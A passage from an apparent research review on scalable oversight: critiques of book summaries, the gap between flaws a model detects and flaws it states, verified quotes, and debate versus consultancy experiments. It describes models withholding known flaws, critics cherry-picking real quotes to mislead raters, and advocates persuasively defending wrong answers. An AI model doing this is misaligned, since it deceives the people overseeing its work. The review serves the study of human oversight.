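Other research also casts doubt on whether suggestions always save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who labeled texts with suggestions from language models were no faster than those who labeled them without. The people with suggestions also had to answer an extra question about the quality of each one, which may have hidden a small saving.

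### The abandoned comparison experiment

Saunders and colleagues originally planned to test critiques on a different task, in which raters pick the better of two summaries, as they do when their choices train a reward model. The team treated the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the correct answer and checked whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it.

Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. Raters made their comparisons faster with help, but the team abandoned the experiment because it would have needed much more labeling to show clear effects.

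The result for human-written critiques suggests that good critiques can improve the verdict as well as the list of flaws. The model's critiques may not have been good enough to improve the verdict, since raters in a separate test judged them helpful substantially less often than critiques written by people. The method may also have understated the benefit, because if all five unaided people missed a flaw that a rater with help caught, that rater's verdict could count as wrong.

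Raters made comparisons faster with critiques, which is the study's clearest evidence that critiques save time. The speedup is useful if raters stayed just as accurate while reading less, but they would also have been faster if they stopped checking and followed the critic. The effect on accuracy was too small and noisy to tell which happened.

### Flaws a model recognizes but does not state

A flaw that the model detects helps the rater only if the critique describes it. To measure how much critiques leave out, Saunders and colleagues compared two abilities of the same model. As a *discriminator*, the model answers yes or no to whether a summary has any flaws, and its probability of answering yes serves as a score. The same model also writes critiques, which have to state what the flaw is. They called the difference between these abilities the *discriminator-critique gap*.

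To compare the discriminator with the critiques, the researchers had the model write two summaries in answer to the same question, then used each method to choose one. The discriminator chose the summary to which it gave the lower score for being flawed. For the other method, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the summary with the less serious flaw was chosen. People then assessed the quality of the chosen summaries. If the discriminator chooses better summaries, its scores must contain information missing from the critiques.

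One of the team's measures was how often the chosen summary beat a random one from the same model. With two summaries to choose from, even a perfect choice would win 75% of the time against a random pick from the pair, because half the time the random pick is the worse summary and half the time it is the same summary, which counts as half a win. Choosing at random would score 50%, which leaves only 25 points between random and perfect choice, so small differences between the two methods are hard to measure.

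For summaries, the discriminator chose better than the critic did, by about the same margin for small and large models. Giving people eight critiques of each summary improved the critic's choices, but they still seemed to fall short of the discriminator's. This is striking because a person was weeding out the critic's bad critiques, while nobody corrected the discriminator.

The gap depends on the task. When the model added six-digit numbers or answered multiple-choice questions about a text, choosing answers by critique worked better than choosing them by discriminator. In those tests, a program with access to the right answer checked the critiques, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

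OpenAI concluded that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". That may be too strong, because a discriminator can be right without identifying any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize the writing style of a person whose summaries often have flaws. Recognizing the style would improve the discriminator's choices, but it would not give the model a specific flaw to describe in a critique.

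A model can also reach the right verdict but give a poor reason for it. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people assess critiques of answers to reasoning problems. The critiques gave the correct verdict 81.3% of the time, but almost a third of those with correct verdicts were of low quality. A test that scores only a model's verdicts therefore overstates how much its critiques would help a rater.

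Suppose a summary invents a character's death, and the model gives it a high flaw score but writes only that a date is missing. The rater confirms the missing date, takes off half a point and approves the summary. The lack of a serious critique is therefore weak evidence that a summary is sound. Showing the rater the score would give some warning, but the rater would have to either trust the score or read the book to find out what was wrong.

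A vague critique doesn't help the rater locate the flaw. One summary in the experiment said that Yafa was afraid soldiers would take her candy, when in fact they took her father. The model's critique was "The answer is incorrect." The rater adopted it and added the correct account, which was possible because the passage was short. With a novel, the rater would not have known where to look.

Many critiques in the data that Saunders and colleagues released give little guidance on what to change. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) classified more than 47% of the summary critiques in a test set as non-constructive. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the critiques and checked about 200 by hand. A critique that doesn't explain how to fix the summary can still help a rater if it identifies the flaw precisely enough to check.

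### From short passages to books

The experiment's main limitation is that its sources were short, which left little room for critiques to help raters. Saunders and colleagues warn that the positive results might not carry over to harder tasks and suggest testing critiques on questions about whole books.

No published experiment seems to have given raters critiques of a summary of a book, or of another source too long to read in the time available, and compared their verdicts with those of people who had read the source. Later work has tried critiques on tasks that take longer for other reasons. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), experienced programmers reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training process, taking a median of about 50 minutes for each. When they started from a model's critique, they commonly rejected some of its comments and occasionally added their own. But they could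 run the code to check whether a reported bug was real, and raters have no similar test for a critique of a novel's summary.

The benefit could be larger for books than for short passages. A rater with five minutes and no help would find almost no factual errors in a summary of a novel, so even a mediocre critic could add a lot. But the critic would have more text to miss things in, and the rater would have more trouble recognizing a false critique. The raters in 2022 kept the share of valid critiques at 71% when they had the whole passage and time to read it. That figure could be much lower for raters who can look up only a page or two.

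Testing this need not be very expensive. *FABLES* recruited people who had already read recent novels for pleasure and paid them $200 per book to check five summaries of it, or $5,200 for all 26 books. Verdicts from readers like these could be used to score a second group that sees only the summaries, the critiques and a few pages of the book.

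## What a quoted passage can and cannot prove

A critic can save the rater a search by quoting the passage its critique relies on. With a chapter number and a few surrounding lines, the rater could check a critique of a 400-page novel's summary in a minute or two. A *verified quote* is one that software has matched word for word against the source, so the rater knows the critic did not make it up. But a critic can use a real quotation to support a wrong critique, and in some experiments, real passages made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

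### From matching words to a justified verdict

Before a verified quote justifies marking a summary down, four things must be true:

1. The words occur in the source.
2. In context, they mean what the critic takes them to mean.
3. Nothing elsewhere in the source overturns them.
4. The flaw they expose matters enough to affect the verdict.

Software can confirm only whether the quoted words appear in the source. A program ignores differences in spacing and typography, searches the text for the quotation, and rejects the quotation if nothing matches. This takes a fraction of a second even for a long novel. A developer can also prevent false quotations by allowing the model, while it writes a quotation, to use only words that continue a matching passage in the source.

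The rater has to judge what the words mean in context. A program would confirm that "Crane poisoned the judge" appears in the source even if the full sentence were "Nobody believed that Crane poisoned the judge." Showing the rater the whole sentence solves that problem. Other cases require more of the surrounding text, because a character may be lying, or "she" may refer to someone last named two pages earlier.

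Reading a quoted passage more carefully does not reveal whether another part of the book contradicts it. Subbiah and colleagues' test included a short story about a curse in which one passage supported GPT-4's false critique and another refuted it. Raters could read that story in minutes, but in a novel the two passages might be 200 pages apart.

Whether a flaw matters also depends partly on the rest of the book. A rater who hasn't read the book can still see that naming the wrong murderer ruins the summary of a mystery, but leaving out a minor character's death may be harmless or serious, depending on what the death leads to.

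### Five flaws in the summary of a mystery

Consider an invented mystery novel with 40 chapters and 400 pages, and this summary of it:

> Mrs. Tully, the cook, finds Judge Pell poisoned in his greenhouse. His niece Ruth is in London that night, so Inspector Amis suspects the gardener, Crane, who never says a word in his own defense. In the end, Amis proves that the judge's lawyer, Strand, killed him to hide a theft.

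The summary has five flaws, and a critic that has read the whole novel can quote something for each of them.

| Flaw | What the critic can quote | What the rater must read | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name: the housekeeper, Mrs. Bray, finds the body | The sentence in chapter 2 where she finds it | A paragraph | That no later chapter reveals an earlier discovery |
| Overturned statement: Ruth was not in London | Her alibi in chapter 5 and her admission in chapter 31 that she took the last train home | Both scenes, about five pages | That no chapter after 31 reverses this again |
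| Omitted event: the judge's clerk drowns | The drowning in chapter 22 | The scene and the summary, about three pages | That the drowning is important to the plot |
| False "never": Crane does defend himself | His protest to Amis in chapter 17 | One page | Very little, apart from how much the error matters |
| Missed theme: the household protects itself by keeping quiet | Four scenes in which someone sees something and says nothing | About ten pages | That these scenes are typical and the theme is central |

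The alibi shows how a verified quote can mislead. Suppose another summary correctly says Ruth was near the greenhouse on the night of the murder. A critic that overlooked chapter 31 might object by quoting her alibi from chapter 5. The rater could read all of chapter 5, find a railway porter who backs up her story, and wrongly mark down the summary. Nothing in the chapter would warn the rater, because the author wrote it to fool first-time readers.

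Searching the book for "Ruth" and "London" might not help either. It would return dozens of passages and could miss her admission, which might mention only "the last train". The rater needs someone who knows about chapter 31 and has a reason to bring it up, which is one argument for debates in which both sides can use verified quotes.

The omitted drowning is easier to confirm. The rater checks that it happens in the book and that the summary, which takes under a minute to read, leaves it out. To show that the drowning matters, the critic could add a second quote, from the last chapter, where Amis explains that Strand drowned the clerk for discovering the theft. Mysteries often include such explanations, but in other novels an event's importance may become clear only from how characters behave afterward.

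A novel's central theme is even harder to prove with quotes. A critic could probably find four scenes in a 400-page novel to support almost any theme, such as money or jealousy. The quotes would prove that the theme occurs, but the rater would need to know the rest of the book to judge whether it is central.

### Why one passage can refute "never" but not confirm it

The statement that Crane never defends himself is a claim about every scene in the book. One quotation showing him defending himself can disprove it, but confirming it requires checking every scene.

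If Crane defends himself on only one of the 400 pages, a rater who reads 20 pages at random has a 5% chance of finding that page. If a search shows that Crane appears on 60 pages, reading 20 of those raises the chance to about 33%. A rater who finds nothing would still have little reason to conclude that he never defends himself.

This puts a critic at a disadvantage when a summary invents something. If a summary says that Crane defends himself and he never does, the critic should say that no such scene exists, but may have no passage to quote. *FABLES* includes another example, the false claim that Patricia confronts June. If a developer accepted only critiques with verified quotes, the critic could still report contradictions and omissions, but not inventions that the book does not contradict.

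One solution is to put the burden of proof on whichever side claims that something exists. The model that wrote the summary would have to quote the scene in which Crane defends himself, and without a quote the rater would have reason to doubt the claim. If the summary says something never happens, the critic would have to quote a counterexample. If the critic doesn't, the rater would provisionally accept the claim, but would have to trust that the critic searched thoroughly and would have reported what it found.

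### Experiments with quotations, 2019 to 2022

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) tested how well people could answer questions about a text from selected sentences. The questions came from two collections of English exams for Chinese students, one based mainly on written passages and the other on dialogues. For each possible answer, a program picked the sentences that would best persuade a question-answering model to choose it. People then read the sentences picked for all the answers and chose an answer without seeing the rest of the text.

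With the written passages, people answered 73.2% of questions correctly from an average of 3.3 selected sentences, compared with 82.3% from the full text of about 18 sentences. With the dialogues, they answered 83.8% correctly from 2.4 sentences and 93.0% from the full 12. These results seem encouraging for a rater with little time, although people who saw none of the text still scored 52.5% on the passages and 43.3% on the dialogues. Measured from those scores, the selected sentences provided about 70% of the benefit of reading the full passages and about 80% for the dialogues.

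Those are also the best results from eight ways of choosing sentences, each tested on 100 questions per collection. The worst method scored 65.7% on the written passages and 70.0% on the dialogues. A rater judging a summary has a harder task, because they have no question to narrow down what to look for.

The same team also tested what happens when people see a single sentence chosen to support one answer. People shown no sentence from the written passages picked a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. That nearly doubled, to 31.1%, when the most persuasive program chose a sentence to support that answer. Every sentence came from the passage, so it would have passed a word-for-word check. The sentences it chose were more persuasive when they supported the right answer, which people then picked 74.6% of the time, up from 52.5%.

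In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained GopherCite, a system that answers questions and supports each answer with a quote from a web page. A program restricted the quotes to text that matched the page exactly. Raters judged whether the answer was a reasonable reply and whether the quote was enough to convince them that all of the answer was true.

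The best versions met both standards on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions on which its reward model gave the lowest scores, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%. Human-written answers with supporting paragraphs met both standards on 83.5% of the factual questions.

GopherCite scored much lower on a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers to be reasonable and supported, but only 22.2% were both true and informative when the team compared them with a list of correct answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses with controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.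 The raters' comments suggest they knew these answers weren't literally true but counted them as supported anyway.

A book summary only has to be true to the book, so facts about the wider world matter less. But a novel may contain slogans, lies and stories within the story, and a quote from any of them can seem to support a false statement about the plot.

Menick and colleagues note that their model, GopherCite, could use only one quote per answer, so it could not combine evidence from different places. They also note that a model can cherry-pick, for example by citing one study when several others failed to reproduce its result. No short quote can support a claim like their example, "No US President was ever an AI researcher", because checking it would require the occupations of every president. They suggest accepting such a claim if an opposing model fails to find a counterexample.

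Cherry-picking is a particular concern because of how the team trained GopherCite. The reward model received the question, the answer and the quote, but not the rest of the page, because the team wanted it to have the same information as the raters. Training therefore rewarded quotes that convinced someone who had not read the page. A critic trained this way on novels could earn as much reward for quoting Ruth's alibi from chapter 5 as for quoting her admission from chapter 31.

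In a few lines of an appendix, Saunders and colleagues describe the most direct test of quotes in critiques of summaries. They retrained their critic to attach supporting quotes from the passage or the summary. When a rater clicked on a critique, the interface highlighted its quotes and offered buttons that scrolled to them.

The quotes did not change how many critiques raters found, but they saved them a little under a minute. The team also tried a much simpler aid, a program that highlighted the longest stretches of text shared by a critique and the passage. This saved almost as much time.

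The appendix gives no sample size or margin of error, so these results are only suggestive. They fit the idea that the quotes mainly helped raters find the right place, which simple text matching could do almost as well. Raters had the whole passage, and the passages were all fairly short. A rater with a 400-page novel would save far more time by going straight to the right page. Text matching would also work less well for a novel, because a critique such as "Ruth lied about her alibi" may share no useful phrase with her admission.

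### Links between a summary and its source

More recent studies have tested links from phrases in a model's text to its source. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, built an interface that shows a summary of a medical note beside the original and highlights the matching passage in the note when readers point at a phrase in the summary. Twenty people used it to answer questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors. The questions were deliberately tricky, and readers had to notice where the summary and the note disagreed.

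Participants answered 70% of these questions correctly with the links and 12.5% with the same two texts without links. They also took 1.8 minutes per question with the links instead of 2.9. Yet they reported about the same confidence either way, which suggests that people without links had little idea how often the summaries had misled them.

This is the strongest evidence for linked passages, but the conditions were favorable. Each question directed readers to the topic where the summary was wrong, while a rater has to find the wrong statement first. A typical note was only about 300 words, so readers didn't have to search far for a contradicting passage. GPT-4 made the links, and medical experts who checked 159 of them found 12 incorrect and another 18 slightly off. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a reader overestimate how accurate a claim is.

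*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect. Models repeated each question with its key facts highlighted, then used the same highlights wherever those facts appeared in the answer. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and short reading problems were correct, with up to two minutes for each. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same kind of answers without them.

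| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers that students judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights made students faster and more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. With highlights, they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, up from 28%. Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still help overall because models are usually right. From their figures, the gain on correct answers would outweigh the loss on wrong ones only if the model were right more than about 75% of the time. Many models are that accurate on easy questions, but a rater's job is largely to catch the model's mistakes, and the students caught fewer of them with highlights.

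The two experiments had different kinds of errors. In the medical summaries, the linked passage often contradicted the phrase that linked to it, so following the link could expose the error. In many of the arithmetic problems, the answer probably used the right facts but reasoned incorrectly from them. The highlights correctly showed where the facts came from, which may have made the whole answer look better checked than it was. A critique with a verified quote carries the same risk when the quote is accurate but the critic draws the wrong conclusion from it.

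*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models (2025)* reports a more favorable result for sources. In its user study, people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when those answers came with sources. When the answer was wrong, they were most accurate if they saw sources without an explanation. This result is slightly unfavorable to critiques, which combine a source with an explanation. Participants also said that the mere presence of sources made answers seem more credible. The study concerned answers to questions, so it gives only indirect evidence about summaries.

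Commercial products now commonly link statements to their sources. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification (2026)* gives the examples of ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM, which attach citations to statements about a user's uploaded documents. It notes that the links don't show users which statements are likely to be wrong, and that users still have to decide whether the cited text supports the statement. A critic can at least help the rater find likely errors by pointing to a particular statement and giving a reason to doubt it.

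### How often a short passage is enough

*FABLES* provides the best evidence on how many errors a short quotation can expose, because its annotators had already read the books. The 14 annotators chose novels published in 2023 or 2024 so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five models each summarized 26 of these books, which averaged 121,000 tokens, by summarizing parts of each book and merging the results. GPT-4 then split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims.

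Annotators marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They explained their decisions and, where possible, quoted evidence from the book. The share of faithful claims ranged from 69% for Mixtral, an open model, to 91% for Claude 3 Opus. Most of the rest were partly supported.

Of the 205 unfaithful claims the researchers analyzed, 38.6% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 31.5% got an event wrong. Another 11.2% gave the wrong cause or effect, 11.2% made a false general statement about the book, and 7.5% misreported what a character thought or felt.

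A single quote can expose some of these errors. One summary said that a woman named Maggie had a brief affair with a doctor called Danny, while the book says outright that they are married. But only a little over a third of the false claims contradicted the book so directly, and half required indirect reasoning. In one of these, a summary said that a character named Dean stirs up tensions with Fawn, a palace server. The annotator objected that the encounter only shows another character, Rennick, being protective of Amelia, and that nothing in the book implies tension. A rater who read only that encounter might well see tension in it, and would need to know more about the characters to judge. Another 7% of the false claims depended on subjective judgment, and 6% required information from outside the book.

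Annotators quoted evidence for all but 107 of the 3,158 claims, in passages averaging about 195 tokens, or roughly 150 words. But the annotators knew the rest of the book, so a quote that settled a claim for them might mean little to someone who hasn't read it.

An experiment with automatic raters supports this concern. Models used different kinds of evidence to judge 723 claims about seven of the books. Annotators had marked 69 of these claims as unfaithful and 654 as faithful. *FABLES* reports separate scores for identifying faithful and unfaithful claims, and the approximate counts below are calculated from those scores.

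| Evidence the model received | Model | False claims caught, of 69 | True claims rejected, of 654 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 55 | 534 |
| Quotes chosen by annotators | GPT-4 Turbo | 57 | 315 |
| Five passages found by keyword matching | GPT-4 Turbo | 41 | 219 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 47 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 41 | 31 |

Even when people who had read the book chose the quotes, GPT-4 Turbo rejected almost half of the true claims. The quotes were often short and hard to understand out of context, and the researchers concluded that the model needed more of the book. With the whole book, it rejected only about 7% of the true claims, but it also accepted most of the false ones. Claude 3 Opus did better on both counts but still accepted about 28 of the 69 false claims. Its mistakes most often involved information from outside the story, common-sense reasoning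 or confusion between characters.

A human rater with one quote and no knowledge of the book is in a similar position to GPT-4 Turbo with the annotators' quotes. People may do better than a model from early 2024, particularly if they can read the surrounding pages. Still, the experiment suggests that a quote should come with enough context for someone who hasn't read the book, and that the critic should state which parts of its argument the quote does not prove. If showing an error takes indirect reasoning, the critic would need to quote several passages and explain how they fit together. The rater could then check each step, but would still have to trust that the critic left out nothing relevant.

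Some true statements are hard to support with quotes. An annotator assessing the claim that a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism" knew immediately whether it was true, but had trouble finding a quotation that proved it. Another said that 20 or 30 quotations would have served for some general claims. A rater would be wrong to dismiss a critique about such a claim just because the critic offered no decisive passage.

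Annotators also complained that important information was missing from 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between a third and two thirds of each model's summaries left out key events. A critic can usually quote the passage that describes a missing event. The annotators could also tell that the event was important, because they had read what came before and after it.

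The models in *FABLES* are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet (2026)* still finds errors in model-written summaries, especially in claims that require reasoning or that combine information beyond what the source states. If newer models have mostly stopped making simple mistakes such as wrong names, a larger share of their remaining errors may be ones that a single quotation cannot expose.

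## Opposing advocates who quote from a text the judge has not read

In the invented mystery, a critic could attack a correct summary by quoting Ruth's alibi and leaving out her admission in chapter 31. A second model that had also read the book and was rewarded for defending the summary would gain from quoting that admission.

In a *debate*, two advocates argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge. If the debate is about a summary, the rater is the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They expected a lie to be harder to defend than to refute, provided the opponent is equally well informed. Models trained to win debates should then learn to avoid claims that an opponent can expose.

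Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single advocate argues to the judge for an answer that may be wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and the judge did not know when. The judge can question the consultant, but there is no opponent to point out what the consultant leaves out.

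### A test with a known right answer

Most of the evidence comes from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, many of them old science fiction stories. A question counts as hard if most people who had 45 seconds to look at the text got it wrong. Researchers studying debate mostly chose hard questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. They kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

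This setup is a form of sandwiching, and it resembles a rater's situation fairly well because the judges could answer the questions if they read the story. The stories are also obscure enough that judges can rarely answer from memory. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

### Two experiments without a benefit

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for right or wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

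The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the whole story. They answered some questions with the story alone, some with the snippets for both answers, and some with the snippets and the arguments. They could click on a snippet to go to its place in the story. They did worst with the story alone and best with the snippets but no arguments. Judges who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference.

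In one question, the judge had to choose what showed the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The right answer was that he didn't expect to be a celebrity in a fashionable bar, and its advocate quoted his surprise when a woman there recognized his space pin. The other advocate defended an answer about Si's behavior at a banquet by quoting a passage in which he would have preferred something more useful than the gold watch he received. Both quotations were real, and neither advocate responded to the other's. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need rebuttals to work.

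*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a round of rebuttals helps judges who have not read the text. New writers attacked the existing arguments and added their own snippets from the text. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pool of 32, and they had up to five minutes for each judgment. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals.

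With snippets alone, judges were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. With the arguments they were right 72.8% of the time, and after the rebuttals 72.2%. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the arguments still made no significant difference. Weak writing doesn't seem to explain this, because two reviewers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for right answers higher than those for wrong ones.

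### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 participants, who took turns as advocates and judges, included 12 students from New York University's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software highlighted as exact. A consultant could write and quote twice as much, so the judge received the same amount of text per round.

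Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. They reported a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1.

Judges reached the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds versus 4.0. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story, or about 170 words, so judges relied on much more than the text they saw. The average score was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, the latter worse than stopping at 50% without hearing anything.

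Judges made about 25 mistakes each in debates and consultancies. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The most common problem in the mistaken debates, at 46%, was that the advocate for the right answer hadn't used important evidence from the story. Michael and colleagues expected better debaters to miss such evidence less often, but they expected judges to have more trouble getting evidence from better consultants.

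The result is encouraging but not very firm. The difference between 84% and 74% only just reached statistical significance. The researchers added consultancy months after they began collecting debates, and six participants were on the research team. When GPT-4 replaced the advocates, debate's advantage disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations and was poor at defending wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one.

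*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results from model debaters. For every turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument and a model picked the most persuasive one. A program checked all quotations against the story, and judges knew to trust only the verified ones. Debates and consultancies each had three rounds and at most 900 words.

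In the final test, 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. On a separate set of questions, judges with no help scored 60%. People with the full text and no time limit had scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, though they would probably do better on the clearer ones Khan and colleagues selected. Model judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without help.

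Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were. With model judges, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This matters because training would push advocates to become more persuasive. In a debate, that pressure applies to both sides, and the side with the right answer apparently has more evidence to draw on.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these results extend beyond one collection of stories. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and four models of varying ability served as judges. In three tasks, including QuALITY, the advocates had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the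 advocates.

When judges could not read the article, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy or no help for all but the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. Where nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but judges were little or no more accurate than when they answered the question alone. Debate therefore seems most useful when the judge, like the rater here, cannot read the text. More persuasive debaters improved accuracy only slightly.

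### Why the results differ

The experiments on QuALITY differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Advocates and judges | Judge's view of the story | Exchange | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | All of it, for 90 seconds | One argument per side | No better than the comparison | Snippets alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | All of it, for up to five minutes | Argument and rebuttal | 72% | 75% with snippets alone |
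| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotes only | Judge asks questions and decides when to stop | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 advocates, human judges | Quotes only | Judge asks questions and decides when to stop | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Model advocates, human judges | Quotes only | Three rounds, some with questions from the judge | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% without help |

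Michael and colleagues suspected that three changes had made debate work: advocates always had to expect another rebuttal, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't skim the story themselves. They didn't test the three separately, but later experiments tested some of them.

Letting the judge ask questions doesn't seem to affect accuracy much. Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read the finished debate. The number of rounds also made little difference when models judged. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and found no improvement in accuracy, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, became less accurate after the second round. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

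Human judges may still need more than one round. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges had stopped after the first round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong. But the paper doesn't report how often judges who stopped that early were right, so this doesn't show that stopping early caused the mistakes.

The quote limits were similar, since Parrish and colleagues also capped each snippet at 250 characters. The role of the quotes changed more. In Parrish and colleagues' experiments, the quotes were a guide to a story the judge could open, while judges in the later experiments saw only the quoted parts of the story. Khan and colleagues used model judges to measure how much the quotes mattered. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because lying was easier. It was highest when debaters could only quote.

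The benefit Michael and colleagues found from debate is consistent with the experiments that found none, because the comparison groups differed. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus snippets with snippets alone, and writers on opposing sides had chosen those snippets to support their answers. Their comparison group therefore already had part of what makes a debate useful, and adding arguments did not improve accuracy. Michael and colleagues compared debate with a single advocate, who might be hiding the decisive passage.

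So the choice of comparison probably explains much of the disagreement. The later experiments show that hearing two sides is better than hearing one, and the earlier ones suggest that the gain may come largely from the quotes. A direct test would hide the story from human judges and compare quotes from both sides with a full debate. Parrish and colleagues used this setup in a pilot for their two-turn experiment. The pilot's 32 judges first answered without the story, using either the snippets alone or the snippets and arguments. But the researchers ran the pilot to choose judges and set a time limit for the main experiment, where everyone could open the story.

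A rater who has a few minutes with a novel is closer to the judges who never saw the story, because that is enough time to read much of a short story but almost none of a novel.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

A consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, and no developer would choose an adviser that bad. Kenton and colleagues conceded that this makes consultancy a weak baseline. Michael and colleagues had chosen it deliberately to represent the worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

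Khan and colleagues' comparison with unaided judges answers part of this objection, since 88% is far above 60%. But a developer who already has a fairly reliable critic wants to know whether adding an opponent would help. Kenton and colleagues studied this by comparing two protocols. In *open consultancy*, the consultant defends the answer it considers right. In *open debate*, one debater does the same and an opponent must defend the other answer. They used existing sessions, keeping those in which the model had defended the answer it gave on its own.

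On the tasks with a hidden article, the model's own answer was right 88% of the time. Judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. They mostly agreed with the consultant, which works well when it is usually right, but they also usually agreed when it was wrong. In open debate, they caught many more of the wrong answers but rejected more of the right ones.

Whether a rater should hear an opponent depends on what the verdicts are for. Suppose an adviser is right about 88 summaries out of 100. A rater who always agrees gives 88 correct verdicts and catches none of the 12 mistakes. Now suppose, using invented rates, that a rater who hears an opponent accepts 90% of the adviser's right verdicts and rejects half of the wrong ones. This rater gives about 85 correct verdicts but catches six of the mistakes. Always agreeing is better for someone who just wants to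 know which summaries are good. If the verdicts are used in training, though, always agreeing rewards every mistake the adviser makes, and the model learns to repeat them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a setup closer to critiques of a summary. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A critic then decided whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the first model defended its solution without a critic. The judge could see the whole problem in both versions.

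The critic improved verdicts for three of the five model combinations, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. In those three, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided nearly all the benefit.

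The critic didn't help in the other two combinations. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked solutions much less often after reading the critic's statements. Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic has to be better than the judge at recognizing errors, and that the judge has to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. They caution that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

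A critic that has read the novel will usually meet the first condition when the rater has not read it. The second is harder to meet, because the rater can check only the quoted passages and whatever else there is time to read. Rebuttals may also be more valuable here than in programming, where the judge has all the evidence from the start. If a critic quotes Ruth's alibi, only a reply will point the rater to chapter 31. In Khan and colleagues' debates, both sides opened at the same time with their own quotes, which may be why one or two rounds were often enough.

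### People, models and training in 2026

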